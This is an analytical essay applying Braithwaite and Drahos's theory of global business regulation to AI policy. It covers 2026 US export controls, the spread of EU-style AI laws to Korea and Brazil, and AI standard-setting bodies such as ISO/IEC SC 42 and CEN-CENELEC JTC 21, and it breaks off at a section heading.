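# Braithwaite and Drahos's Global Business Regulation and International AI Standard-Setting

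## The book's argument and its idea of webs of influence

*Global Business Regulation*, published by Cambridge University Press in 2000, is a study of how rules for business spread from one country to the rest of the world. John Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian National University, and Peter Drahos, a law professor then at Queen Mary University of London, wrote it before governments had rules for artificial intelligence (AI). AI now raises the problem they studied. Companies sell the technology across borders, a handful of governments are writing the first rules for it, and no world authority can impose a single set.

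Braithwaite, and later Drahos, was based in Canberra at RegNet, the Regulatory Institutions Network, a research group that studied regulation by states, businesses and civil society. Valerie Braithwaite founded the group, according to *Regulatory Theory*, a collection of its work. RegNet has since become the university's School of Regulation and Global Governance.

Braithwaite and Drahos based their account of a very large process on interviews with individuals. In *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards* (1999), an article that previewed the book, they say they had interviewed 500 people since 1990, all of whom had personally helped to build an international regime. They organised the material into thirteen case studies: property and contract, finance, corporations and securities, trade and competition, labour standards, the environment, nuclear energy, telecommunications,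 drugs, food, and transport by sea, road and air. In *John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos and Global Business Regulation*, Halliday and Schmidt (2010), who interviewed the pair about the ten years this took, note that English was nearly always enough and that much of the story lay in the power centres of the United States and Europe. This made the research feasible but also limits its findings. The book's boldest claim, that talk does more than threats, may also be overstated because people who negotiate for a living may overrate negotiation.

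### Actors, principles and mechanisms

Braithwaite and Drahos describe every case in terms of actors, principles and mechanisms. The actors include states, organizations of states such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), companies, trade associations, campaigning groups, the general public after a disaster, and "epistemic communities", meaning experts who share a technical language and a view of how regulation should work. A principle is a general aim such as national sovereignty, transparency or harmonization (making rules the same across borders). *Regulatory Globalisation* (Drahos 2017) explains that a principle, unlike a rule, does not prescribe a specific action. A mechanism is a process that makes one state's regulation more like another's, or links the two.

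*Mechanisms of Globalization*, one of the book's closing chapters, lists seven mechanisms. Military coercion spreads rules through the use or fear of armed force; after the invasion of Iraq, the American administrator there rewrote parts of the country's patent law. Economic coercion does so through actual or threatened trade sanctions. Under a system of reward, a country adopts a rule because someone offers it a benefit for doing so. Modelling is learning a way of regulating from an example conveyed in words and images, which takes more understanding than copying an act. In reciprocal adjustment, countries negotiate freely and each agrees to change its rules. Non-reciprocal coordination also moves countries towards common rules, but some of them do not believe they share an interest in the move. Capacity-building means supplying the skills and institutions that a willing country lacks.

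Drahos gives an example that illustrates most of the scheme. An American negotiator wants a developing country to strengthen its patent and copyright law. The motive is strategic trade, the promotion of American exporters, but the negotiator never mentions this and speaks instead of "world's best practice". The other side invokes national sovereignty and adds that it has no courts or officials to run such a system. The American may then offer money (reward) and experts (capacity-building), or lose patience and suggest that the country is in breach of its obligations and could face sanctions (economic coercion).

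Braithwaite and Drahos drew forty-four general conclusions from the thirteen cases. No single mechanism explains all the cases, but modelling comes closest. *The Struggle for a Sovereignty of the People* calls it the most consistently important mechanism, and in some ways more useful to the weak than to the powerful. Coercion proved more effective than reward, and military force mattered more than Braithwaite and Drahos had expected. *Conclusions* (2000) ranks the United States as by far the most influential actor. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), was beginning to approach it, while Japan was "remarkably weak". When the United States and the Commission agreed on a direction, global rules usually followed it. Large American corporations enlisted the power of states more regularly than any other actor.

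### Why they reject realism

Braithwaite and Drahos think realism describes their evidence badly, although some of this sounds like an argument for it. Realism is the school of international relations that explains outcomes by states pursuing their interests with whatever power they have. It has one type of actor and one abstract mechanism, the pursuit of interest, whereas *Regulatory Webs and Globalization Sequences* reports that the spread of regulation never involved just a single mechanism or one or two types of actor. Even the exercise of American power involves private actors. In disputes over intellectual property, company lawyers document the failings of a developing country's law and give the details to US officials, who use them as leverage.

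The success of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader is even harder to explain with theories that start from who holds power. Drahos points out that much of social science would have predicted that Nader's campaigns of the 1960s would fail. But they led to safer cars and air travel in the United States, and activists in other countries took up the approach.

A realist can reply that Nader needed the American state to act, and that realists would expect the finding about Washington and Brussels anyway. Drahos answers that a realist who stretches "power" to cover persuasion has given up the simplicity that made the theory attractive. That is a fair point against the stretched version, but it doesn't settle how much the plain version, in which power means armies and markets, would explain by itself.

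### Strands and ties

Braithwaite and Drahos replace realism's single variable with the web of influence, the many actors and mechanisms that together make a rule effective, though each alone may be weak. The web's strength comes from the ties between these strands, and strategic skill is knowing which strand to tighten and when.

American nuclear power is their clearest example. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate its own plants. INPO can advise and persuade, but it has little power over a utility that refuses to listen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can impose legal penalties but is not very good at persuasion. When the two are linked, each makes up for some of what the other lacks. A utility that ignores its peers at INPO still has to deal with the Commission, so it is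 presumably more willing to listen to them.

INPO's architects also created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurers, so that INPO could revoke the insurance of an uncooperative utility. They later decided against the idea, because losing insurance would immediately damage a utility's bond rating and its standing on Wall Street, perhaps ruinously. "It would be kind of like having a nuclear bomb in your arsenal," one of them told Joseph Rees, who published a study of the institute in 1994. Such a severe penalty is hard to threaten credibly over a badly run control room, because nobody expects an industry's own institute to bankrupt a member.

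Braithwaite and Drahos divide webs of influence into webs of dialogue, which work by persuasion and shared practice, and webs of coercion, which work by threat or sanction. In *Globalization and Regulation* they report that actors prefer dialogue. In their 1999 article they go further, arguing that compliance with global standards spreads more through dialogue than through coercion. Drahos's main explanation is that a government that threatens sanctions must sometimes impose them to be believed, and doing so costs money and loses it friends and votes. The United States keeps many countries on its trade watch lists but seldom moves to sanctions. With India, for example, it has security interests to consider. Dialogue can also change what the parties think they want, as when two countries discover that a common technical standard would suit them both.

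Braithwaite's own earlier work qualifies the claim that dialogue matters more. Colin Scott, writing in the same volume as Drahos, describes the "enforcement pyramid" that Braithwaite devised with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. A regulator starts with education and advice, moves to harsher penalties if the firm does not comply, and returns to milder measures when it does. The advice works because the penalties exist, so dialogue would not work as well without them.

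### A voluntary framework and an export ban

American policy on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, cast doubt on the claim in the summer of 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, according to an article in Lawfare. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). On paper, the order set up a web of dialogue, because developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before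 release, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Early readers disagreed about Trump's executive order on AI testing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the framework but criticized the order for not making it mandatory. Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, said it was already mandatory in practice. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

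Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government turned to coercion. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic what the trade expert Chris McGuire, speaking to ChinaTalk, called an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that imposes export controls on one company. It required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for the general public, released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. If that is right, this is an example of a large American corporation using state power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable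 5, Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not backed its position with detailed written evidence. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concluded that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

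Whether this refutes Braithwaite and Drahos is a matter of interpretation, because Conner writes about licensing, not webs. The case against them is that US policy consisted of talk for ten days, then the government pulled one company's best products from the market, and two weeks later the next company did as the government asked. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and it probably did. But OpenAI described the request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and nobody can say whether it would have refused without the ban.

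Another reading is that two webs are tied together, as with INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government used its sanction for eighteen days and then went back to previews and requests, but companies now had reason to believe its threat. The sanction also did harm at home, as Drahos would expect, because a measure aimed at foreigners took an American product away from Americans. The Commerce Department used this penalty within two weeks of the order, whereas INPO's architects could have used one as severe but did not.

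This second reading fits the sequence of events better, though it supports only part of the argument. Officials and companies do seem to prefer dialogue, and they returned to it quickly. But this case can't show whether dialogue achieved more than coercion, because each depended on the other. It is also an awkward test of a claim about rules that cross borders, since it involved one government dealing with companies within its own borders.

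The AI framework's secrecy is a separate problem for the book. *Contests of Principles* names transparency as the principle that had gained ground most consistently, strongest in finance and somewhat restricted in nuclear regulation. Transparency is at least as restricted in the AI framework as in nuclear regulation. Only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not find out which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Braithwaite and Drahos put much of their hope in citizens' groups that learn to pull the right strand of the web, which groups cannot do if the strands are hidden from them. Anthropic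 said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set down in statute.

### Ghosh's objections

In the review essay *Modeling Globalization from the Bottom Up*, Shubha Ghosh (2005) called the book masterful but was disappointed by it. The essay opens with the film *Hotel Rwanda*, in which a hotel manager keeps a thousand refugees alive with cash, imported liquor and a telephone call to the Belgian airline that owns the building. Commerce and human striving are inseparable in that story. Ghosh's first complaint is that a study confined to business regulation separates the two and leaves an incomplete picture of globalization.

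The next concerns what the theory can explain, and Ghosh tries it on two lawsuits. In South Africa in 2003 a campaigning group argued that drug companies were abusing their dominant position by refusing to license patented AIDS medicines, and the country's competition commission agreed. This is the book's politics in action, with the principle of competition set against the principle of property. *Cuno v. DaimlerChrysler*, from 2004, is more awkward. A citizens' group headed by Nader challenged the tax breaks that the city of Toledo, Ohio, had given a car maker, and a federal appeals court struck them down. Here too a citizens' group beat a corporation. Yet the ruling protected local firms from a newcomer, which is hardly pro-competitive, and it moved power from a city to the national level. (The Supreme Court undid the ruling in 2006 on the ground that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.)

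Ghosh's main complaint is that the book has no broader narrative. It offers many separate pictures of regulation and one set of blueprints for activists, but doesn't explain the forces that drive the whole. Ghosh compares it with three views of globalization: an aesthetic one that accepts markets and looks for room to play within them, a cultural one concerned with the ethnic hatreds that markets can inflame, and an economic one that treats trade as a conflict between nations over industries. Ghosh finds a little of each in the book, which "ultimately fails to cohere". Ghosh thinks this leaves only liberal interest-group politics on a global scale, and that readers may wonder whose ends all this activity serves.

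Braithwaite and Drahos can answer some of this criticism. They set out to show that no master mechanism exists, so its absence is a finding, and they write in the chapter *Concepts* that their scheme is compatible with more abstract theories. They also make clear that they have citizens' ends in mind. The book closes with a history in which sovereignty passes from the crown to parliament and then to the people, and with strategies for citizens who want to speed up the last step. Ghosh reports that history but does not count it as the missing narrative. *Cuno* is harder to answer. The book explains how a weak group can win, but a group that follows its advice and wins may still leave citizens no better off. The scheme offers little on ethnic conflict.

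### Can the theory be wrong?

According to *Conclusions*, each web is so complicated that it calls for "clinical diagnosis" more than for general laws. A doctor can explain why one patient fell ill without being able to predict who will be next. Braithwaite and Drahos take the idea from the social theorist Jon Elster, who held that social scientists can often identify the mechanism behind an event but can rarely state in advance the conditions that trigger it. This modest view of social science may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Successful talks can be explained by a strong web of dialogue, and failed talks followed by sanctions can be explained by someone tightening a different strand. The theory would therefore have fit the events of June 2026 whichever way they turned out.

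Drahos's defence is that simple mechanisms such as coercion and reward are often observable, unlike the dialectic of Marx or Hegel, so a researcher can look for them. *Contests of Principles* even opens with the hypothesis that principles play no role in the globalization of business regulation. The evidence refuted this hypothesis, but that was easy to do, since it is hard to picture a trade negotiation in which nobody appeals to a principle.

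The book's comparative findings can be tested against evidence, which might have shown that modelling mattered in fewer domains than coercion, or that agreements between Washington and Brussels had little effect. Later events can also overturn these findings, and Drahos accepts that one is now dated. By 2017 the American and European duopoly faced rivals, and he quotes Pascal Lamy, who as head of the WTO said in 2008 that nobody could propose a new rule without sounding out countries like China, South Africa and Indonesia. A later survey of the field, *Globalization and Business Regulation*, finds both scholars and practitioners moving away from the ideal of convergence on a single set of global rules. The web of influence is a method of diagnosis, so it cannot be refuted in this way and should be judged by whether it finds causes that other methods miss.

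Writers on AI have seldom used the book this way. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites it once, in passing, beside "new governance approaches" such as enforced self-regulation, an idea from a 1982 article by Braithwaite. The book itself is about how rules cross borders, a subject that Hadfield and Clark's proposal also touches. They want governments to license private regulators and to require AI companies to buy services from one, and they expect these regulators to operate in many countries at once, with a licence from each. Although Hadfield and Clark do not say so, in Braithwaite and Drahos's terms the private regulators would be ties between national systems, and their hold over a company would depend, as INPO's does, on the backing of a state.

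## Modelling, model mongering and the spread of EU-style AI rules

In *Modelling, Globalization and the Politics of Empowerment* (2000), the book's chapter on modelling, Braithwaite and Drahos report finding modelling at work in every regime of business regulation that had become global. AI offers a new test of this idea. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, a broad law on the technology, and many people expected other countries to copy it. Whether they have, and why, depends on what counts as copying.

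### Learning, imitation and coercion

*Global Business Regulation*, as quoted by Ghosh, formally defines modelling as "observational learning with a symbolic content". The symbols are the words and images that convey the example. Imitation is just one actor "matching the actions of another, usually close in time". A parliament that copies a foreign statute clause by clause may only be imitating, whereas one that works out the statute's purpose and rebuilds it to suit local courts is modelling. A law can therefore differ considerably from its foreign original and still be a good example of modelling.

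Force can also produce similar laws, even when nobody in the country adopting them admires the original. In *Regulatory Globalisation*, Drahos gives the example of Japan's antimonopoly law of 1947, a product of the American occupation.

Modelling is harder to tell apart from several governments reacting separately to the same problem. Braithwaite and Drahos give the example of the hole in the ozone layer, which many countries recognized at the same time. They took similar measures against the chemicals responsible, and the hole is enough to explain that. But Braithwaite and Drahos also note that most developed countries, and many developing ones, founded national environmental agencies between 1971 and 1972, although some had suffered far more environmental damage than others. If damage had been the cause, the agencies should have appeared at different times. They make the same argument about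 1989, when crowds protested in every communist society except North Korea and Cuba, even though economic growth differed widely among these societies.

The dates show that something other than damage led governments to create these agencies, but it need not have been modelling. The United Nations held a major conference on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972, and some governments may have wanted an agency to represent them there. Braithwaite and Drahos could reply that governments see each other's models at conferences. To settle the point, a historian would have to find out what the founders of each agency had read and whom they had visited.

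How a rule spreads may also affect how well it works afterwards. In Ghosh's summary of the book's case studies, contract law spread through modelling and reciprocal adjustment, intellectual property law spread through coercion, and contract law was easier to put into practice. However, traders everywhere want enforceable contracts, so the subject of the law may explain this difference just as well as the way it spread.

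### Offering a model until somebody takes it

Model mongering is the deliberate use of modelling, in which an advocate offers a regulatory model to one country or organization after another until one adopts it. In their 1999 article, Braithwaite and Drahos advise campaigning groups to look for a government that thinks its own companies would gain from being first. Their reasoning comes from Michael Porter, who studied what makes companies internationally competitive. He advised companies to locate where regulation is tough and likely to spread, because they learn early to make products that other countries will later require. Companies gain this advantage only if other countries follow, so those that have already paid to meet the higher standard have a reason to lobby for it abroad, alongside the campaigners who proposed it.

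Mongers also depend on people with other motives. Drahos lists model missionaries, who preach a model's virtues; mercenaries, who hope to profit from it; misers, who would rather adopt a model than invest in their own; and modernisers, who want to look progressive. Shared beliefs also help mongers, as when British policymakers took an interest in American telecommunications deregulation because they already favoured deregulation.

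Weak actors can use modelling because it takes few resources. A consumer group can write a model law, but it can't impose trade sanctions or pay a government to change its rules. Braithwaite and Drahos therefore see modelling as the one mechanism open to weaker actors. They found that well-resourced businesses commonly conspire to change global regulation, and that campaigners can also change it, but "against the odds". Modelling gives weak actors no advantage over powerful states, which write models too. Drahos notes that other countries study American models even where the size of the US economy makes them a poor fit.

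### The Brussels effect

The best-known model for AI law comes from a strong actor, the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms. In de facto spread, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide, as Apple and Google did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In de jure spread, other governments pass similar laws. The GDPR inspired laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020.

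De facto spread depends on access to the European market and isn't modelling, because no foreign legislature has to learn anything. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out Bradford's five conditions: a market that companies want to be in, a regulator able to impose its rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, demand that holds up under regulation, and a product that is hard to split into European and non-European versions.

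De jure spread may result from modelling, pressure or coincidence. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) described four routes while the AI Act was still a proposal. A government may adopt the EU's blueprint because it thinks the blueprint will be good. The EU may promote it in international negotiations. A government may find similar rules cheaper to introduce because companies already follow the EU's. The EU may also attach conditions, for instance in trade rules. In Braithwaite and Drahos's terms, the first route is modelling and the last is reward or economic coercion, although the paper does not classify them this way.

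Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that EU-style rules would partially spread, both through companies' products and through other states' laws. They thought companies would offer EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems abroad, because building two versions might mean changing a basic feature early and then maintaining both. They expected less of this for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They thought states with close trade ties to the EU were particularly likely to adopt similar laws, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States.

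By 2025 the forecast about laws looked too generous. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa found few copies of the EU's AI Act. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Bologa named only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, although Canada's bill had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Britain, Japan, Singapore and others preferred lighter rules. Bologa blames the Act's complexity, the costs it imposes before a product is launched, and the EU's decision to move ahead of international talks. Many governments also see more benefit than risk in AI. Bologa adds that one highly publicised failure could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law. This is consistent with Drahos's view that modelling has most influence after a disaster.

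Almada also expects the AI Act to have less influence than the GDPR, because of both friction and resistance. The friction comes from the EU's limited powers over fundamental rights, which may leave its Act no stricter than a foreign law, and from many countries' lack of experts to apply its rules on high-risk systems. That shortage would presumably be worst for model misers, who have most to gain from a ready-made law. Companies may also resist by lobbying against EU rules they find cumbersome, and legislators who want digital sovereignty may choose not to follow the EU.

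Crum argues that AI does not meet the last of Bradford's conditions. Internet platforms depend on networks that are hard to divide by country, but AI applications work more like plug-ins, which providers can easily tailor to each market. Crum also thinks the Act is too procedural to copy, since it leaves many standards for later and uses different systems of supervision for high-risk applications and general-purpose models. Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Under it, governments share broad goals but don't know which methods work, so each of them, including the EU, keeps its own powers, learns from the others and borrows selectively.

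This is close to modelling, which also involves learning and interpretation. The theories differ mainly over power, because Braithwaite and Drahos expect a superpower's regulatory model to attract more attention than its merits deserve. Crum's point about divisibility is stronger for a car's software than for a frontier model. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in June 2026, but sorting them by country is easier. If a law regulates how a company trains a model, however, the company can hardly comply only in Europe.

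### South Korea's selective borrowing

To find out why a foreign law resembles the EU's, one can ask what its drafters borrowed, who brought them the idea, and whether they needed the law for access to the European market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in effect since 22 January 2026, is a good first case. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU's Act and Colorado's.

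The Korean law resembles the EU's AI Act most clearly in its categories. According to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it covers only high-impact AI, high-performance AI and the transparency of generative AI. The EU's Act similarly lists high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and has separate rules for general-purpose models and for telling people when they are dealing with AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under two sets of Korean duties.

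Both laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives Korea's as 10²⁶, ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure as Korea, which suggests that Korea's drafters had more than one regulatory model to learn from.

The obligations differ more. Bologa notes that Korea has no equivalent of the EU's bans on practices such as social profiling. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Bologa's contrast with heavy inspection before launch in Europe is overstated, because Crum describes the EU's procedure for high-risk systems as essentially self-certification.

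Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a Korean fine including failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating a corrective order and refusing an inspection. These fines are more a penalty for ignoring the ministry than for building a dangerous system.

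Korea is generally deferring even those fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Lawmakers have meanwhile added measures to promote AI. Since 21 July, amendments have required public bodies to give AI products priority consideration, according to Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

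It is less clear who brought the European ideas to Seoul. Almada reports that people sometimes describe the Korean law as influenced by the EU, but doesn't endorse the description, and we can't tell from a resemblance who brought the ideas. Prestige may have played a part. Jie reports that officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, and those officials sound like Drahos's modernisers. The EU had legislated for frontier AI earlier, although it could enforce those rules only from August 2026.

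Korea did not need the law to gain access to the European market. Almada points out that the EU's Act covers any provider whose system's output is used in the EU, so a Korean company selling there must comply whatever the law is at home. *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins in Earnest* (Lee and Nam, 2026) reports that when EU enforcement began, Korean industry expected little extra effect in Korea but thought companies expanding abroad had to prepare. The GDPR put more pressure on governments, because countries that met its standards could exchange data freely with the EU. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to a country that copies it.

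The Korean law therefore looks like selective modelling, with the EU as one source among several. It is also becoming a model itself. *AWS Calls Korea's AI Basic Act a Global Reference Case* (Shim, 2026) reports that in October Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, called the law a reference case for global regulation. AWS liked its first year of guidance before punishment. In Drahos's terms Amazon looks like a model mercenary, since it sells AI services and would presumably profit if lenient rules spread.

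### Brazil, Norway and Switzerland

Brazil's legislators borrowed more of the EU's structure. A 2023 bill sorted AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and Almada reports that it also aimed to reinforce the European emphasis on fundamental rights. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024, but it was still pending in the lower house when Bologa wrote in 2025. By then industry had weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems. Modelling is plausible because Brazil had earlier drawn on the GDPR, so its lawyers and officials already knew European digital law. As in Korea, exporters would have to obey the EU's Act whether or not Brazil passed its own. But a bill shows only which bans and penalties its drafters wanted, and this one was still changing in Congress.

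Norway and Switzerland show how market access can affect whether a country adopts EU rules. Bologa reports that Norway is incorporating the EU's Act into its own law, whereas Switzerland has rejected that approach and will amend existing laws. Both are rich countries that trade heavily with the EU, but only Norway belongs to the single market through the European Economic Area, an agreement that commits it to adopting relevant EU legislation. Norway's law will be a much closer copy of the Act than Korea's, but it is weaker evidence of modelling because a treaty explains it. Switzerland still wants its rules to be compatible with the EU's so that its companies don't suffer.

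### Borrowed words and borrowed duties

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that one country learned from another. Almada notes that the EU took its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so the same definition in a foreign law may have come from the OECD rather than the EU. A foreign law that reproduced an oddity of the European text, such as its list of high-risk uses, would be stronger evidence. Drafting records could show whether officials worked from that text, and who gave it to them.

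To find borrowed obligations, a researcher would have to compare what each law requires of companies, the deadlines, and the consequences of refusing. Later changes to the laws would also help. The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, and a country that then postpones the matching duties is probably still following the European model. A country that keeps to its own timetable may have borrowed the rules but stopped following the EU, or may never have borrowed them.

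The last kind of evidence is what regulators and companies do once a law is in force. Little of this will come from Korea before 2027, when it may start to impose fines. Even then, corrective orders will probably matter more than fines. A large AI company can ignore a €21,000 fine, but an order to change or suspend a product would affect its business.

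## How standards ratchet up or down, from ISO 9000 to AI safety rules

A country that has borrowed a rule can later tighten or relax it. Braithwaite and Drahos report in their 1999 article that rules on safety, the environment and financial security became stricter more often than they became weaker. Critics of globalization often expect the opposite, because governments compete for investment and may offer weaker rules to get it. Braithwaite and Drahos agree that such races to the bottom happen. In the 1970s, for instance, a good deal of asbestos manufacturing moved to developing countries.

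The rules that became stricter include those on air and sea safety, prescription drugs, nuclear plants, child labour and money laundering. Other economic regulation mostly loosened, as governments cut tariffs, dropped exchange controls and deregulated telecommunications. Intellectual property was the exception and became more strictly regulated. Longer patents strained health budgets, so a stricter standard is not necessarily a better one. Standards can also change direction, as when the Reagan and Thatcher governments lowered capital standards for banks in the early 1980s, then raised them later in the decade after banking crises.

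AI rules fall on both sides of this divide. A duty to report that a model has helped somebody attack a power grid is a safety rule, like those for aircraft. A duty to document the software that ranks job applicants also protects people, but companies and many politicians treat it as a cost of doing business. If the pattern holds for AI, safety duties for the most powerful models should get stricter, while paperwork requirements for everyday business software should face pressure to loosen. Braithwaite and Drahos made no such prediction, and anyone who already knows which rules got stricter can easily classify them to fit the pattern.

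### How disasters strengthen weak agreements

The typical upward sequence begins with campaigners in one or more important states. Those states then lead a push for global rules, but at first they get only a framework agreement, which sets out general principles and leaves binding detail for later. Braithwaite and Drahos found that nearly every global agreement on business regulation at first deeply disappointed the groups that had lobbied for it. Later, a disaster causes alarm around the world and governments strengthen the agreement, and they strengthen it again after a second disaster.

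Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is one of dozens of disasters in the book that led to stricter rules. Industries also tighten their own rules after disasters, as the chemical industry did when it set up its Responsible Care programme after the gas leak at Bhopal in India.

Braithwaite and Drahos therefore advise campaigners to keep a variety of reform plans ready and bring out the right one when a disaster occurs, rather than plan around the most important issues. The advice is practical, but it makes the choice of which problems get attention depend on chance. The theory also has a selection problem, because a study of regimes that became global will tend to miss disasters that changed nothing.

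### Raising standards by other means

Campaigners can also divide business. In 1977, the US Congress added an ozone amendment to the Clean Air Act. Braithwaite and Drahos say the United States moved so early because American business was split. DuPont, the biggest company involved, expected large profits from substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone. Environmental groups later had both the US government and American companies on their side when they set out to persuade Europe, and the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to control these chemicals, followed in 1987. Braithwaite and Drahos conclude that campaigners can almost never defeat the US government, the European Union and businesses from both at once, but can win if they recruit one side.

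Another strategy is continuous improvement, the management idea that results should be measurably better every year. The idea appears throughout ISO 9000, a family of voluntary quality management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Much of ISO 9000's power came from purchasing, because large companies and defence departments could tell their buyers to deal only with certified suppliers. Voluntary standards also come up in lawsuits, which companies fear more than prosecution. When ISO drew up ISO 14000, its standards for environmental management, American business fought to keep out the requirement for continuous improvement found in a European scheme, and partly succeeded. Its resistance suggests that it expected the standards to have real effects.

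German regulators developed a different approach, based on the best available technology. They set the standard at the result the best technology achieves and let companies reach it by any method. If a foreign company invents something better, German industry gets time to match or buy it. Each invention can therefore raise the standard. American regulators, in Braithwaite and Drahos's account, use the same phrase to force a specific technology on companies, which discourages invention.

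Some rules also need better enforcement, and for this Braithwaite and Drahos recommend gatekeepers, actors on whom potential rule-breakers depend and who gain little from the breach. Their example, which draws on a 1994 study by Ronald Mitchell, is oil discharged at sea. Treaties that obliged states to prosecute ships for spilling oil achieved nothing. Mitchell showed that requiring tankers to carry equipment that prevents discharges, such as separate tanks for ballast water, did work. Classification societies, which certify ships, would not classify a tanker without the equipment. Insurers would not insure an unclassified ship, and no builder wanted to make one. Compliance with the equipment rules reached 98% worldwide.

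### The committees that write AI standards

AI has its own equivalent of ISO 9000, called ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42, a joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced it in 2023. The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies. The standard sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems, including how to assess risks, document data and keep customers informed. Independent auditors can certify that an organization follows it. The certificate covers the organization's procedures, so it doesn't prove that any particular model is safe.

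Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, described how such voluntary standards gain force. Governments may require them by law or in their purchasing, trade treaties encourage countries to use them, and customers may insist on them. Cihon also argued that markets give companies little reason to adopt standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from any sale. A hospital can demand a certificate from its software supplier, but a laboratory experiment has no buyer to demand one. This is a serious gap for frontier AI because some of the risks arise before a model has any customers.

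The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business association, wants governments to rely on these standards. The book's *Conclusions* single it out because for seventy years it had recorded its members' customary practices and published them as model rules. In its July 2025 paper *AI governance and standards*, the Chamber called for market-driven standards, asked governments to use them in procurement, and described ISO/IEC 42001 as their cornerstone. It also warned that separate European standards could fragment markets. The Chamber is doing roughly what the book describes, except that it is promoting another body's standard rather than its own rules.

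The EU chose to write its own standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 but ruled it unsuitable because its aims and definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which an organization can read as its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights.

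A committee called JTC 21 writes the European texts. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set it up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and seven Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Organizations for small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment also take part, with EU funding. The small-business organization chairs the working group on risk and quality management.

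Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group. But it also said it had no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Outsiders therefore can't check either claim. Even an accurate count wouldn't show who dominated, because a company can pay someone to draft full-time and a charity often can't. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards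 for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

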